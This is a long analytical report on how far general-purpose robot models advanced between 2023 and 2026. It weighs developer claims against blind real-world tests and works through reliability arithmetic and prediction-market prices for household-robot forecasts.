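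Until April 2026, the best results still came from fine-tuning a separate copy of a model for each difficult chore. On 16 April, Physical Intelligence's *π0.7* (2026) presented a single model that matched those specialists at folding laundry, making espresso and building boxes. Labelling the training data made this possible. Developers had to keep clumsy demonstrations out of earlier models' training data because the models would imitate them. For π0.7, Physical Intelligence kept the clumsy demonstrations and labelled each with its speed and quality. At run time the operator asks for fast, high-quality work, and the model draws on everything it has seen while imitating mainly the good examples. It can also receive a generated picture of how the scene should look at the end of the current step.

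In the first of two experiments that went beyond familiar tasks, Physical Intelligence asked the model to fold T-shirts with a pair of UR5e arms, heavy industrial arms for which it had no laundry data. The Decoder's *Physical Intelligence shows robot model with LLM-like generalization, flaws included* gives the success rate as 80 percent. The operators who had collected the folding data on a smaller robot, and who averaged 375 hours of teleoperation practice, did about as well when they first tried the job on the UR5e. The two robots differ so much in size and position that the model had to fold in a substantially different way. In 2023 Brohan and colleagues had not expected web data to produce any new motions. The model did produce a new motion here, but it drew on a mixture of robot data, and another robot had practised the chore at length.

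In the second experiment, the robot had to cook a sweet potato in an air fryer, a task for which nobody had recorded a demonstration. Given a single instruction, it made a few false starts and completed only part of the task. It did much better when a person talked it through the steps. After several such sessions, the company used the coaching to train the part of the system that chooses the next step, and the robot could then do the task without a coach. Nobody had to teleoperate it at any point.

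It is unclear how new the air fryer task was to the model. After a long search, Physical Intelligence found two recordings in its own data of a robot closing an air fryer, along with some related material in a public dataset, but none of it looked much like the task in the experiment. As datasets grow, even the people who trained a model cannot easily tell whether a task is absent from them. A claim that a robot did something it had "never seen" was easier to check in 2023, when the list of skills had seven entries.

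### Scale in the later part of 2026

Many of the releases after April 2026 were larger. *Xiaomi-Robotics-1* (2026), published in July, scaled training to more than 100,000 hours of real-world trajectories, about ten times as much as $\pi_0$ used. In November *ScaleVLA* (2026) scaled a VLA to 552 billion parameters, ten times as many as the largest RT-2. NVIDIA released GR00T N1.7 and GR00T 2 during the year, and the start-up Generalist released GEN-1. Speed had been one of RT-2's main practical weaknesses, and on 17 November Google announced Gemini 4 Hydrogen as a faster model for general-purpose robotics. Kadam and Parsa include that release in their survey.

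Forecasters should be careful about treating a model's size alone as evidence of what it can do. The larger of the two RT-2 models did better than the smaller, but the link between size and ability is weaker across the whole series of models. The network that tidied unfamiliar bedrooms in 2025 had a little over 2 billion parameters, less than a twentieth of the largest RT-2, which could not fold a towel. Most of the progress in between came from more varied demonstrations and better ways of producing movements. Ten times more hours of data is a better sign of progress than ten times more parameters, if the hours come from many different homes and tasks.

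### Which kinds of novelty the tests covered

The models first improved at handling new objects and new wording, and those gains have held up in every later model tested for them. Transfer between different robot bodies came next, first with pooled data in 2023 and then with whole skills in 2025 and 2026. The first serious test in new homes came in April 2025. Entirely new tasks came last and have the thinnest evidence. In the best-documented case, which involved a sweet potato, the task was only half finished. *MESA* (November 2026), an evaluation framework, measures compositional generalization, the recombining of known skills, separately from semantic and spatial generalization. That seems right, because success at one has been a poor guide to success at the others. RT-2, for example, could find the person with glasses but could not wipe a table.

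Appliances are a large gap in what robots can do. Homes contain hundreds of models of dishwasher, oven and washing machine, with different latches, racks and buttons. Rivière and Denain found in February 2026 that robots had shown only limited use of kitchen appliances other than dishwashers. Figure had the most complete dishwasher demonstration, in which its humanoid loaded and unloaded dishes, added detergent and started the wash. The robot handled only larger items, not forks or knives, and Figure had not shown it doing the task in a second kitchen. The air fryer experiment two months later was a first step with a single appliance.

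Rivière and Denain suspect that familiar objects in odd states are a bigger challenge than a new location, and in early 2026 they found no tests of this. For example, a robot has to treat a plate with dried egg on it differently from a rinsed one, and load a nearly full dishwasher differently from an empty one. The $\pi_{0.5}$ trials show why such tests are rare. To compare models fairly, Black and colleagues used the same items for every model within a comparison and gave each trial a defined starting point. A test that let everything vary as it does in a real kitchen would need far more than ten trials per task.

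Demonstrations of precise skills are also hard to interpret. Physical Intelligence has shown a robot unlocking a door with a key, which surprised the engineer who had proposed the challenge. He told Scientific American that he had "wildly underestimated" what robots could do with cameras and simple grippers. Rivière and Denain noticed that the robot turned the key the right way round without looking at the keyhole, so it had probably learned that particular lock. The video is good evidence of dexterity but almost no evidence that the robot could open other locks.

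The home tests were also short. The longest $\pi_{0.5}$ demonstrations ran for 10 to 15 minutes, with staff on hand to set up the next trial. Black and colleagues list memory as a limitation, for instance when a task takes the robot from room to room or depends on where somebody put something earlier. A family would want the robot to work for months, including when guests visit or a glass breaks. Some companies have reported much longer runs, mostly of one repeated task, which belong with the evidence on reliability.

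The dates below are the relevant ones for checking whether a forecast moved at the right time. The results come from the models' developers unless the table notes otherwise.

| Date | Release | Main transfer result or new element | Kind of novelty |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | RT-2, Google DeepMind | 62% in unfamiliar conditions, against 32% for RT-1 | Objects, surroundings, instructions |
| October 2023 | RT-X, 21 institutions | About 76% on skills from another robot's data, against 27% for RT-2; universities ran some of the trials | Robot bodies |
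| June 2024 | OpenVLA, university-led group | 16.5 points better than RT-2-X on 29 tasks, free to download | Objects, instructions |
| October 2024 | $\pi_0$, Physical Intelligence | Long, dexterous chores in settings close to the training data | Dexterity |
| February 2025 | Helix, Figure | Humanoids picked up unfamiliar household items; no success rates | Objects |
| March 2025 | Gemini Robotics, Google DeepMind | More than double the scores of earlier VLAs under changed conditions | Scenes, instructions, movements |
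| April 2025 | $\pi_{0.5}$, Physical Intelligence | Chores in new rooms about as well as a model trained on those rooms | Homes |
| September 2025 | Gemini Robotics 1.5, Google DeepMind | Skills moved between three kinds of robot | Robot bodies |
| November 2025 | $\pi^*_{0.6}$, Physical Intelligence | Practice on its own attempts | Speed and success on known tasks |
| April 2026 | $\pi_{0.7}$, Physical Intelligence | 80% at folding T-shirts on a robot with no folding data; air fryer partly used without coaching | Robot bodies, tasks |
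| July 2026 | Xiaomi-Robotics-1, Xiaomi | More than 100,000 hours of training data | Amount of data |
| November 2026 | ScaleVLA | 552 billion parameters | Model size |
| November 2026 | Gemini 4 Hydrogen, Google | Faster model for general-purpose robotics | Speed |

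## How reliably the robots worked

Most of the transfer tests gave partial credit and lasted only a few minutes, so forecasters still needed to know how often a robot finishes a job in ordinary use. The broadest attempt to find out is Rivière and Denain's February 2026 assessment for Epoch AI. They chose six household chores, looked for the best robot of any shape at each one, and gave each chore one of five grades.

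The lowest grade, "early research stage", means robots have done only fragments of the task. "Significant limits in lab" means they have the individual skills, but only under severe constraints. "Validated in lab" means they have most of the required abilities and are reasonably reliable in controlled conditions. "Pilot deployment" means real use in a limited area or role, and "production deployment" means proven commercial value. No household chore was graded above "validated in lab".

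| Chore | Grade | What robots had done | What was missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cook simple meals | Early research stage | Grilled meat, made a sandwich, made an omelette | Pasta, salad, learning a new recipe from a few examples |
| Water plants | Significant limits in lab | Poured water from a can | Aim (water went on leaves and floor), new plants and places |
| Clean a kitchen | Significant limits in lab | Loaded a dishwasher, wiped counters, cleaned a greasy pan | One robot that does the whole job |
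| Take out the trash | Significant limits in lab | Carried a bag out of a building, dropped a bag into an outdoor bin | Lifting the bag out of an indoor bin and closing it |
| Fold basic laundry | Validated in lab | Folded T-shirts, towels and jeans, some of them in a new home | Commercial use on a full range of clothes |
| Tidy a bedroom | Validated in lab | Put clothes in baskets and made beds in new homes | Success on the first try |

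Some of the gap in grades between the top and bottom of the table comes from how Rivière and Denain defined each chore. A laundry robot was allowed to take up to ten times as long as a person and didn't have to undo any buttons. A cooking robot had to learn new recipes from fewer than ten demonstrations, a stricter requirement than many buyers would set.

Physical Intelligence reported 95 percent success folding T-shirts and shorts and 75 percent on harder items such as jeans. At those rates, a wash of sixteen T-shirts and four pairs of jeans would give about two badly folded items on average, and the jeans would account for more than half of the failures. SpeedFolding had already achieved 93 percent in 2022 with the one shirt it had trained on. Since then, robots have improved mainly in the variety of clothes they can fold and places they can work. Hugging Face's *Unfolding Robotics* (2026),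 an openly documented project, reached 90 percent on random T-shirts after about 131 hours of demonstrations on eight robot set-ups, which makes Physical Intelligence's figure more believable.

Household robots would have to become more reliable to match the robots that already work in warehouses. Roboticists whom Rivière and Denain interviewed put the reliability of those warehouse robots above 99 percent, and possibly at 99.9 percent.

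### The Robot Olympics

The roboticist Benjie Holson, not Physical Intelligence, chose the tasks in the Robot Olympics, a list of everyday challenges with a bronze, a silver and a gold task in each of five categories. Physical Intelligence's *Moravec's Paradox and the Robot Olympics* (2025) describes fine-tuning the company's $\pi_{0.6}$ model on these tasks, in most cases with less than nine hours of new data per task.

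The company claimed gold in three categories, for going through a self-closing door, using a key and cleaning a greasy pan. It claimed silver in the other two, for turning a sock inside out and for picking up a mess with a dog-waste bag. The robot was physically unable to do the two remaining gold tasks. Its gripper was too wide to reach inside a shirt sleeve, and it could peel an orange only with a metal tool, which the rules did not allow.

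Across tasks of very different difficulty, the robots on average succeeded in 52 percent of attempts and got 72 percent of the way through a task. An ordinary vision-language model with no robot pretraining, which Physical Intelligence fine-tuned on the same tasks, never completed one and averaged 9 percent progress. The pretraining made a very large difference, but a family would not keep a robot that failed at half its jobs. The company said it had not done everything it could to raise the success rate, so 52 percent is not the upper limit.

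Holson told Scientific American that he had expected key insertion and peanut-butter spreading to require a sense of force, but the robots did both using only cameras. Anyone who shared his expectation had good reason to move up their forecast of when a robot would first succeed at a dexterous task, but little reason to expect unsupervised housework sooner.

### Long runs at one job

The highest success rates come from robots that repeat one job all day. In April 2025, the start-up Dyna Robotics announced its DYNA-1 model with a 24-hour run in which two fixed arms folded napkins. *A Robot Learns How to Fold Napkins* (Pierce, 2025) describes how the arms took each napkin from a stack, folded it four times and put it in a bin. They folded more than 850 napkins at 60 percent of human speed, with a success rate of 99.4 percent. The company said in its announcement that nobody had to intervene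 (RoboticsTomorrow, 2025).

All of these are company figures from an internal test, though SiliconANGLE (2025) reports a slightly different count of more than 700 napkins. With 850 napkins, a 0.6 percent failure rate is about five bad folds. If the attempts were independent, that result would be consistent with a true failure rate between about 0.2 and 1.4 percent. So the run was long enough to show that the robot succeeded well over 95 percent of the time at this job, on that day and with those napkins.

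Dyna's commercial work is more persuasive because customers paid for it. According to Rivière and Denain, its robots at a company called Monster Laundry folded more than 200,000 towels for ten commercial clients in three months, and 99 percent passed the quality check. That leaves about 2,000 rejected towels, or 22 a day. The 99 percent figure doesn't measure how often staff had to help. heise reports that Dyna's robots run for up to 16 hours a day in hotels and laundries. Towels and napkins are flat, rectangular and nearly identical, unlike a family's washing.

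Physical Intelligence used $\pi^*_{0.6}$, the model that learned from its own attempts, for more varied work. An unsigned online summary, *Pi\*0.6 (pi-star-zero-point-six)*, lists making espresso from 5:30 a.m. to 11:30 p.m., folding 50 items of laundry in a row and assembling 59 chocolate boxes in a factory. It reports success rates of 97 percent for T-shirts and about 90 percent for boxes, and attributes a halving of the failure rate on difficult tasks to the new training. These are the developer's own results, reported second-hand, so they deserve less weight than Dyna's towel results. They do suggest that practice can remove many of the errors that remain after learning from demonstrations.

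In February 2026 Physical Intelligence described work with two customers. A Weave Robotics laundry robot running $\pi_{0.6}$ at a dry cleaner's operated autonomously 92 percent of the time, according to RoboHorizon's *Physical Intelligence AI Hits 92% Autonomy in Real-World Robot Trials* (2026). Ultra used the model to pack warehouse orders at 165 items an hour. The company reported that $\pi_{0.6}$ succeeded more often at packing than $\pi_{0.5}$, and that adding Ultra's data to the pretraining made it faster.

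### Remote operators

A robot that is autonomous 92 percent of the time needs a person for about 38 minutes of an eight-hour shift. Autonomy differs from success rate, because a robot could finish every job and still have a low autonomy figure if a human takes over whenever it gets stuck.

Remote help can make a robot look more capable than it is. Rivière and Denain note that NEO, a home humanoid that the company 1X offers for $20,000 or $500 a month, has watered plants in a demonstration, but apparently not autonomously. Such a video is evidence of what the robot's arms and hands can do, but not that the robot can decide what to do. Robot arms and hands could already do useful work under remote control in 2007. Loki Robotics, which makes cleaning robots, said its machines had worked eight-hour shifts in offices and on campuses for over six months, and acknowledged that many unusual situations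 required teleoperation.

Remote operators also let companies sell household robots before the robots are reliable. If a robot does 20 chores a day and each failure takes an operator ten minutes to fix, one operator working eight hours could look after 48 homes at a 95 percent success rate. At 52 percent, the same operator could look after only five, and the service would cost nearly as much as a human cleaner. A forecast about sales could therefore come true well before a forecast about unaided housework, and the resolution criteria have to specify whether remote help counts.

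### From a success rate to a day's housework

A success rate of 95 percent sounds high, but many chores consist of steps that must all go right. Loading a dishwasher means opening the door, pulling out the rack, placing each dish, adding detergent, closing the door and starting the wash. If each step succeeds with probability $p$ and the steps are independent, the chance of completing $n$ of them is

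$$P = p^n$$

A robot that succeeds at each step 95 percent of the time would complete a ten-step chore about 60 percent of the time ($0.95^{10} \approx 0.60$). To complete the whole chore 95 percent of the time, it would need to succeed at each step about 99.5 percent of the time.

The table applies this formula to several success rates. The third column assumes that the rate applies to whole chores and that a household robot does 20 chores a day. The last column gives the number of attempts, all successful, that a tester would need to show with 95 percent confidence that the true rate is at least that high.

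| Success rate | Chance of completing ten steps | Failures at 20 chores a day | Perfect attempts needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 6% | 5 a day | 11 |
| 95% | 60% | 1 a day | 59 |
| 99% | 90% | 1 every 5 days | 299 |
| 99.4% | 94% | 1 every 8 days | 498 |
| 99.9% | 99% | 1 every 50 days | 2,995 |

Rivière and Denain think that a robot that folded laundry and cleaned with more than 90 percent reliability could open a large consumer market at around $20,000. At 90 percent, a robot doing 20 chores a day would fail at two of them. Buyers might accept a crumpled shirt but would be unlikely to accept a broken glass or a tap left running, and a single percentage doesn't distinguish between these failures.

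Real failures are not independent, so the formula's result can be too high or too low. Some failures have a lasting cause. The $\pi_{0.5}$ robot had persistent trouble with certain drawer handles, so it might fail every time in a home with those handles and never in the house next door. An average success rate of 95 percent could mean one failure a day in every home, or a robot that always fails in one home out of 20 and never in the others. An early mistake can also make later steps harder, as when a badly placed plate blocks the dishwasher rack. Success rates from separate tests of each step are then too optimistic for the whole chore.

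Recovering from errors raises the overall success rate. If the robot notices every failed step and can try once more with the same 95 percent chance, each step succeeds with probability $1 - 0.05^2 = 0.9975$, and ten steps succeed 97.5 percent of the time. If only half of the failures allow a second try, ten steps succeed about 77 percent of the time. A robot can try again after dropping a sock but not after breaking an egg. For chores with objects that are hard to damage, learning to notice and correct mistakes may therefore improve reliability more than a small gain in first-try success.

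In Dyna's napkin run, the robot folded about five napkins badly, but no human had to step in because it could still move on to the next napkin. According to SiliconANGLE, Dyna considers it a common problem that other models make errors a few hours into a shift, which a person then has to fix.

### How many trials a claim needs

The last column of the table comes from a short calculation. If the true failure rate is $f$, the chance of $n$ attempts without a failure is $(1-f)^n$. A tester who wants to rule out a failure rate of 5 percent or more needs this chance to be at most 5 percent when $f = 0.05$:

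$$n \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln 0.95} \approx 58.4$$

Showing with 95 percent confidence that a robot fails less than 5 percent of the time takes 59 attempts without a failure, or 93 attempts with one failure. The terms of one Manifold market on household robots use the same 5 percent limit. Berkeley's robot folded 50 towels without a failure in 2010, nine short of the 59 needed. Ten perfect trials, a common number in robotics papers, rule out only failure rates above 26 percent at the same confidence level.

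Very few studies have run enough trials to measure reliability. One that did is *A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation* (2025), by the Toyota Research Institute's LBM team. The team trained large behavior models, the institute's term for generalist robot policies, on about 1,700 hours of demonstrations and compared them with policies trained from scratch on one task each. It ran 1,800 trials on real robots, 50 for each combination of task, model and condition. Rivière and Denain put the number of simulated trials at 47,000.

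The researchers took unusual care to keep the comparison fair. The operator did not know which model was controlling the robot. Each model ran once from every starting position, in random order, and the operator reset the objects by matching the camera view to a stored image. Other staff rechecked about 27 percent of the runs and found a 2.3 percent discrepancy in the success judgements. Errors of that size hardly matter when robots succeed about half the time, but they would be larger than the 0.6 percent failure rate that Dyna reported.

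Fine-tuned versions of the pretrained model did better overall than the single-task policies and needed less data. On the task of setting a breakfast table, a version fine-tuned on 15 percent of the demonstrations beat a single-task policy trained on all of them. The advantage also grew when the team changed the conditions. In simulation, the fine-tuned model was clearly better on 3 of 16 familiar tasks under normal conditions and on 10 of 16 after the change, although the change lowered success on most tasks.

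The study's absolute success rates don't show how reliably robots would work in homes, because the team deliberately made the tasks hard enough for robots to succeed about half the time. The study does contain a good example of correlated failures. On a simulated task that involved turning a cup upside down, the fine-tuned model succeeded in a third of 200 runs, and in 89 of the 200 the robot never moved from its starting position. The tests were blind, but the team was evaluating its own models.

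*RoboArena* (Atreya, Pertsch and colleagues, 2025) had evaluators at seven universities compare seven models. An evaluator arranged a scene, wrote an instruction and ran two models one after the other without knowing which was which. The evaluators made 612 such comparisons and also ran the other five models on each task, for a total of 4,284 runs. This ranking was more accurate than one from a conventional test with 17 fixed tasks. A fine-tuned version of $\pi_0$ performed best. The blinding mattered partly because Sergey Levine, a co-founder of Physical Intelligence, co-wrote the paper.

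RoboArena mainly ranks models against each other, so even the best of its seven models may be unreliable. Volunteers can also distort the results. The robotics blog itcanthink, in *What Do Robotics Leaderboards Tell Us About The State of Robot Learning?*, describes teams that often left unfinished some of the comparisons they had taken on. If a team stops when its own model is losing, that model will be ranked too high.

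Other groups have set up central tests on real robots, including Yakefu, Xie and colleagues (2025) in *RoboChallenge*. *RoboDojo* (2026) tested ten models on 18 tasks with ten trials each, and expert teleoperators attempted the same tasks with the same arms. The human score helps show whether a failure comes from the model or the hardware. If an expert with more than 1,500 hours of practice cannot do the task with those grippers, a better model probably won't help much.

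### Small changes in the scene

A high score can also depend on conditions that the test doesn't vary. Most recent VLAs do so well on LIBERO, a set of simulated manipulation tasks, that their scores no longer distinguish them, according to *See What Matters* (2026). *LIBERO-Plus* (2025) adds seven kinds of disturbance to the same tasks, such as a moved camera, different lighting, reworded instructions or a different starting position for the arm. Under these disturbances, OpenVLA succeeded 15.6 percent of the time on average, and a later variant, OpenVLA-OFT, succeeded 69.6 percent of the time.

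The averages combine very different success rates for different disturbances. OpenVLA-OFT still succeeded 89 percent of the time with changed lighting, but only 56 percent with a moved camera and 32 percent when the arm started in a different position. The last two weaknesses are a problem for a household robot on wheels, because its viewing angle and arm position relative to the dishes change slightly each time it parks at a counter.

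Later designs have reduced the problem. The model in *Beyond World-Frame Action Heads* (2026) describes movements relative to the robot's current view instead of in fixed coordinates. Its success rate was 70 percent with a moved camera and 66 percent with a changed starting position. But in *LIBERO-MOR* (November 2026), the success rate of NVIDIA's GR00T N1.7 fell from 63 percent to 46 and then 29 as the researchers moved the camera farther. Errors in the reported position of the gripper lowered it even more, while extra objects in the scene did not lower it. All of these results come from simulation, where the models had trained on a small set of scenes, so they are more useful for identifying weak points than for predicting a failure rate in a real kitchen.

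### An independent test in ordinary places

*RoboColosseum* (Nguyen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports the most informative real-world test so far, which ran from 17 September to 28 October 2026. Paid full-time operators tested robots at 124 sites in Singapore, Malaysia and China, including homes, offices, libraries and food courts. The test compared five VLAs and three general-purpose AI models, using four types of robot.

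In the open part of the test, operators made up tasks from whatever was at hand, and the models received no training for them. All 5,699 comparisons were blind. The operators rated the tasks' difficulty from 1 (easiest) to 10. The models succeeded in 30.7 percent of attempts at tasks rated 1 to 4, and in 0.4 percent at tasks rated 9 or 10. No model had a success rate above 13 percent in any of the six task categories, which included picking and placing and handling soft objects.

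The general-purpose models, which their makers had not built as robot controllers, made more progress than a VLA in 394 of 901 direct comparisons and less in 265. At this level of difficulty, specialised robot training did not yet guarantee an advantage. Some of the authors had helped develop MolmoAct2, which ranked first among the VLAs in every category, though the operators could not have knowingly favoured it.

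The second part of the test resembles the way companies prepare a demo. The researchers recorded 100 demonstrations of each of 20 tasks, at the test site and with the same robot, and fine-tuned all five VLAs on them. Each model then had 25 attempts per task. In the open part, $\pi_{0.5}$ had ranked last of the five VLAs on the Franka research arm. After fine-tuning, it succeeded 84 percent of the time on the Franka and 93.6 percent on a pair of YAM arms, with tasks such as closing a microwave door and sweeping with a dustpan.

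The two parts used different tasks, so fine-tuning does not explain the whole gap. The gap does help to reconcile company claims of 95 percent with figures such as the one in *Humanoid Robot Hype Meets an 88% Household Task Fail Rate* (Ticong, 2026), which comes from Stanford's AI Index. A VLA can be quite reliable at a job it has practised in the same place but very unreliable at arbitrary tasks set by a stranger. At 100 demonstrations per chore, a family with 20 chores would need 2,000 demonstrations, which would take about 33 hours at a minute each.

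Even after fine-tuning, success was uneven. LingBot-VLA v2 opened a drawer with the Franka in all 25 attempts but never put a marker in its holder. With the paired arms, operators stopped two series of 25 attempts early for safety reasons, LingBot-VLA v2's on a drawer after one attempt and GR00T N1.7's on a microwave after nine.

On the fourth robot, a Unitree G1 humanoid, no model completed any of five tasks, which included folding a towel and loading a washing machine. Each model had 125 attempts, enough to put its true success rate on these tasks below about 2.4 percent. The best model got 23 percent of the way through a task on average. GR00T N1.7, from a series NVIDIA designed for humanoids, was second at just under 23 percent, and $\pi_{0.5}$ averaged 16 percent.

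Nguyen and colleagues did not test $\pi_{0.7}$, Gemini Robotics 1.5 or Figure's Helix, and $\pi_{0.5}$ was already a year and a half old. The best private systems would probably have scored higher, perhaps much higher on a humanoid built by the same company. Forecasters can only guess by how much until those companies submit their models to a blind test in places they have not prepared.

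## How household-robot questions moved on Manifold and Metaculus

The price in Manifold's play-money market *Will a reliable and general household robot be developed*, which covers developments before 2030, fell from 67 percent in January 2025 to 49 percent by December. Between those months, Physical Intelligence published the first good evidence that a robot could do chores in homes it had never entered. By December, 640 people had traded in the market.

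### The terms of the Manifold market

For a YES, someone anywhere in the world must develop a robot that meets all of these conditions before 1 January 2030:

- It finds its own way around a variety of homes, including homes with pets, different floor surfaces and more than one storey, and it handles fragile objects safely.
- It does at least five complete chores from a list of six: cleaning, laundry, dishwashing, cooking, care of indoor plants and basic pet care.
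- It adapts to the household's routines and follows specific instructions.
- It works at least as well as most people, takes at most five times as long, and fails no more than 5 percent of the time. A failure is any error that a human must put right for the chore to reach even a minimum standard.

Independent reviews, testimonials or case studies must document all this in real homes, with satisfied users.

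A robot may skip only one of the six kinds of chore, so it must be able to cook or look after plants. In its February 2026 assessment, Epoch AI rated neither above "significant limits in lab". It also described robots as typically 3 to 10 times slower than people, so some would miss the time limit on chores they can already do. The wheeled robot from the $\pi_{0.5}$ tests would fail the requirement about storeys because it can't climb stairs. One early trader wanted the creator to waive that requirement, and another replied that moving between floors was much easier than washing dishes.

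The terms require a robot to perform very reliably but don't require rigorous proof that it does. Showing a failure rate below 5 percent takes 59 attempts without a failure, or 295 if each of the five chores has to pass separately, but a handful of good reviews might satisfy the terms. The creator also kept some discretion, so the price partly reflects how strict traders expect the creator to be.

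The terms set no limit on cost either. One trader, who gave even odds of success within a year, thought the first such robot might cost $1 million to run and need spare parts at $100,000 each. Traders disagreed about whether the mention of satisfied users means the robot must be on sale. One argued that anyone outside the developer who used a robot would count as a user, including people who hired it for a single job.

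The household market requires autonomy, so remote operation does not count as success. A related Manifold market, *Which Company will be the first to sell 100.000 humanoid robots*, faced the same issue in October 2025, when 1X opened pre-orders for its humanoid NEO. The market's creator ruled that NEO did not qualify because remote operators did most of the controlling. Strong sales of NEO would not settle the household market either.

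### Prices and comments up to December 2025

The market is older than RT-2. In an early comment on Manifold, a trader wrote that the market had a bit over seven years left, which dates the comment to late 2022. The trader considered a YES extremely unlikely and compared the robot with the Roomba, factory robots and self-driving cars, as a forecaster starting from the historical record might. Someone else observed that most people were betting NO and that one enthusiast seemed to account for most of the price. The surviving prices start in 2024, so they cannot show whether RT-2 made any difference in July 2023.

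When Figure announced its second humanoid in August 2024, a trader posted the link and commented that success was not too far away. Trades displayed near that comment were at 49 and 50 percent, and another trader was offering to buy YES at 40. Some months later, someone asked what had changed since August, noting that the price "went from 40 to 60 percent". The Manifold price had reached 67 percent by 17 January 2025 and had fallen to 52 percent by 12 July.

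| Date of copy | Price | Traders | Implied yearly rate | Price if January's rate had held | Main releases since the previous copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17 January 2025 | 67% | 560 | 20% | 67% | |
| 12 July 2025 | 52% | 599 | 15% | 63% | Helix, Gemini Robotics, $\pi_{0.5}$ |
| 24 November 2025 | 53% | 636 | 17% | 60% | Gemini Robotics 1.5, Figure 03, $\pi^*_{0.6}$ |
| 16 December 2025 | 49% | 640 | 15% | 59% | |

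A saved page can show a price older than the save date, so each date is the latest possible date for its price. The price also moved between saved copies. One trader called 60 percent far too low, and the reply mentioned about four and a half years to go, which suggests that the price was still, or again, near 60 percent around the middle of 2025.

### How a fixed deadline lowers the price

Some of the fall between January and December came from the passage of time alone, and the implied yearly rate separates that part from a change of mind. If the price is $P$ and $T$ years remain, the rate is

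$$h = 1-(1-P)^{1/T}$$

In January 2025 there were 4.96 years left, so a price of 67 percent implied a rate of $1-0.33^{1/4.96}$, or 20 percent a year. By 16 December no robot had met the terms and 4.04 years remained. A trader who still believed in 20 percent a year would then have paid

$$1-(1-0.20)^{4.04} \approx 0.59$$

The passage of time therefore accounts for about 8 of the 18 points that the price lost. The other 10 points reflect traders' lower estimate of the robots' chances. A price of 49 percent in December implies about a 15 percent chance each year, roughly a quarter lower than in January.

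Nearly all of that loss of confidence came before 12 July. The July price implied a 15 percent chance per year, and at that same rate the price would have fallen to 48 or 49 percent by December because less time remained. Traders therefore became no more pessimistic overall in the second half of the year, even though the price ended three points lower.

A constant yearly chance is a simplification, because most traders probably expected robots to improve, with success much more likely in 2029 than in 2025. A trader who gave 2025 only 5 of the 67 percentage points would have lowered their forecast to $0.62/0.95$, or 65 percent, after a year without success. Almost all of the fall to 49 percent would then reflect lost confidence rather than the passing of a year. The drop of a quarter in the yearly rate is therefore probably a low estimate of how much confidence traders lost in 2025.

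The choice of starting month matters even more. In mid-August 2024, a price of 40 percent would have implied a rate of about 9 percent a year, and a price of 50 percent about 12. By December 2025 the rate was 15 percent, higher than either. Traders had therefore become more optimistic about household robots since August 2024 but less optimistic since January 2025. The simplest explanation is that their optimism was near a temporary peak in January.

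These prices were all well above the roughly 10 percent chance that the record of earlier home robots suggested for a robot on sale by the end of 2030. A somewhat higher figure is justified because the Manifold terms don't require the robot to be on sale, but they also require better performance than many buyers would.

### Whether any release moved the price

Attributing a price change to a release would ideally take prices from just before and just after the release, with no other important news in between. The surviving copies are weeks or months apart, so they can rule out a large, lasting rise between two dates but cannot isolate the effect of one model.

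The late 2024 rise is the best candidate for a VLA effect, because Physical Intelligence published $\pi_0$ that October. But AI in general was also advancing quickly. The trader who gave even odds for the following year mentioned o1-preview, a reasoning model OpenAI had just released, but no robot model. In the surviving comments, traders link to robots from Figure and 1X, but nobody names RT-2, $\pi_0$ or $\pi_{0.5}$.

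Three major releases came out between January and July 2025, but the implied rate fell by a quarter. Traders could have been impressed by the releases without bidding the price up, because the January price of 67 percent already reflected an expectation of a great deal of progress. A trader who expected robots to tidy unfamiliar bedrooms in 2025 had no reason to buy more when one did. The price would rise only if results were better or came sooner than traders had assumed. If they had assumed reliable robots by the summer, even the $\pi_{0.5}$ tests could have disappointed them, since that robot often needed more than one try.

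Traders argued most fully about Figure 03, Figure's third humanoid, which the company presented in a polished video in October 2025. One trader wrote on Manifold that the robot now had nearly all the required skills. Another thought the video looked incredible but proved little, because the company could have arranged the scene, fine-tuned the robot for it and filmed several takes. A third asked whether anyone would trust the robot with an iron. The first trader conceded that ironing was missing and that the other laundry skills were imperfect, but still felt that laundry was very close. The reply was that the last improvements are often the hardest, and that an edited promotional video can't show whether a robot does any laundry task dependably in the real world.

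The sceptics had the stronger argument. Their objections focused on what separates a demonstration from a reliability test, and the market's 5 percent limit depends on reliability. But the optimist had a fair point about time, with more than four years left and clear gains since the market opened. The price was 53 percent on 24 November, one percentage point higher than in July, so the video had at most a small lasting effect.

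In December a trader on Manifold asked why the price had not risen over the past year. Another replied "because timelines have extended in general", meaning people now expected advanced AI of every kind to take longer. If that is right, the fall in the household market had little to do with robots specifically.

A smaller Manifold market, *Robot assembles IKEA furniture using printed instructions, before 2030?*, moved the other way that autumn, rising from 30 percent in October to 40 percent in November. Its terms allow a robot trained specifically for furniture assembly, so progress in fine-tuning matters more there than in the household market. However, the number of traders had grown only from 51 to 55, and one or two confident buyers could have caused the whole rise.

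### What play money does to the price

The household market had more than ten times as many traders as the IKEA market, but a few people with large balances still affected it through limit orders, which are standing offers to trade at a stated price. In December 2025 one trader offered to buy 10,000 units' worth of YES at 46 percent, and earlier that year another had offered 5,000 units' worth of NO at 55 percent. While such offers stand, other traders have to fill them before the price can move past. Orders like these, as well as steady opinion, may help explain why the price stayed between 49 and 53 percent in the last three copies.

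The trader with the offer at 46 percent would have kept buying up to 70 percent with unlimited play money. Another was still confident but had run out of capital. In a real-money market, they could borrow or bring in outside funds if they were sure of a profit. On Manifold, the price can stay below the probability they believe is right because their balances are small.

Distant deadlines make this worse. A commenter on the blog Astral Codex Ten, apparently one of Manifold's founders, acknowledged that long-running markets can be inaccurate because tying up money for ten years isn't worth it. In December 2025, a trader who thought the true chance was 55 percent could buy YES at 49 and expect to gain about 12 percent by 2030, or 3 percent a year. Traders can put the same play money to better use in markets that close next month, so they may leave errors of five or six points uncorrected for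 years.

Manifold says on the page for its question *Robot Childcare by end of 2030?* that its forecasts are on average within 4 percentage points of the true probability. That figure can be calculated only from markets that have closed, so it is little evidence of accuracy on questions with deadlines around 2030. The move from 53 to 49 percent between 24 November and 16 December is about the size of that average error, but the 15-point fall in the first half of the year is much harder to explain as noise.

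### Metaculus forecasts during 2025

In autumn 2025, 53 forecasters on Metaculus had a median date of August 2032 for a reliable and general household robot. The 25th percentile was April 2029, and the 75th was June 2038. This forecast appeared in a list of related questions beside Metaculus' *When will there be a robot available for sale* (2024), which is about a robot that can change a baby's nappy.

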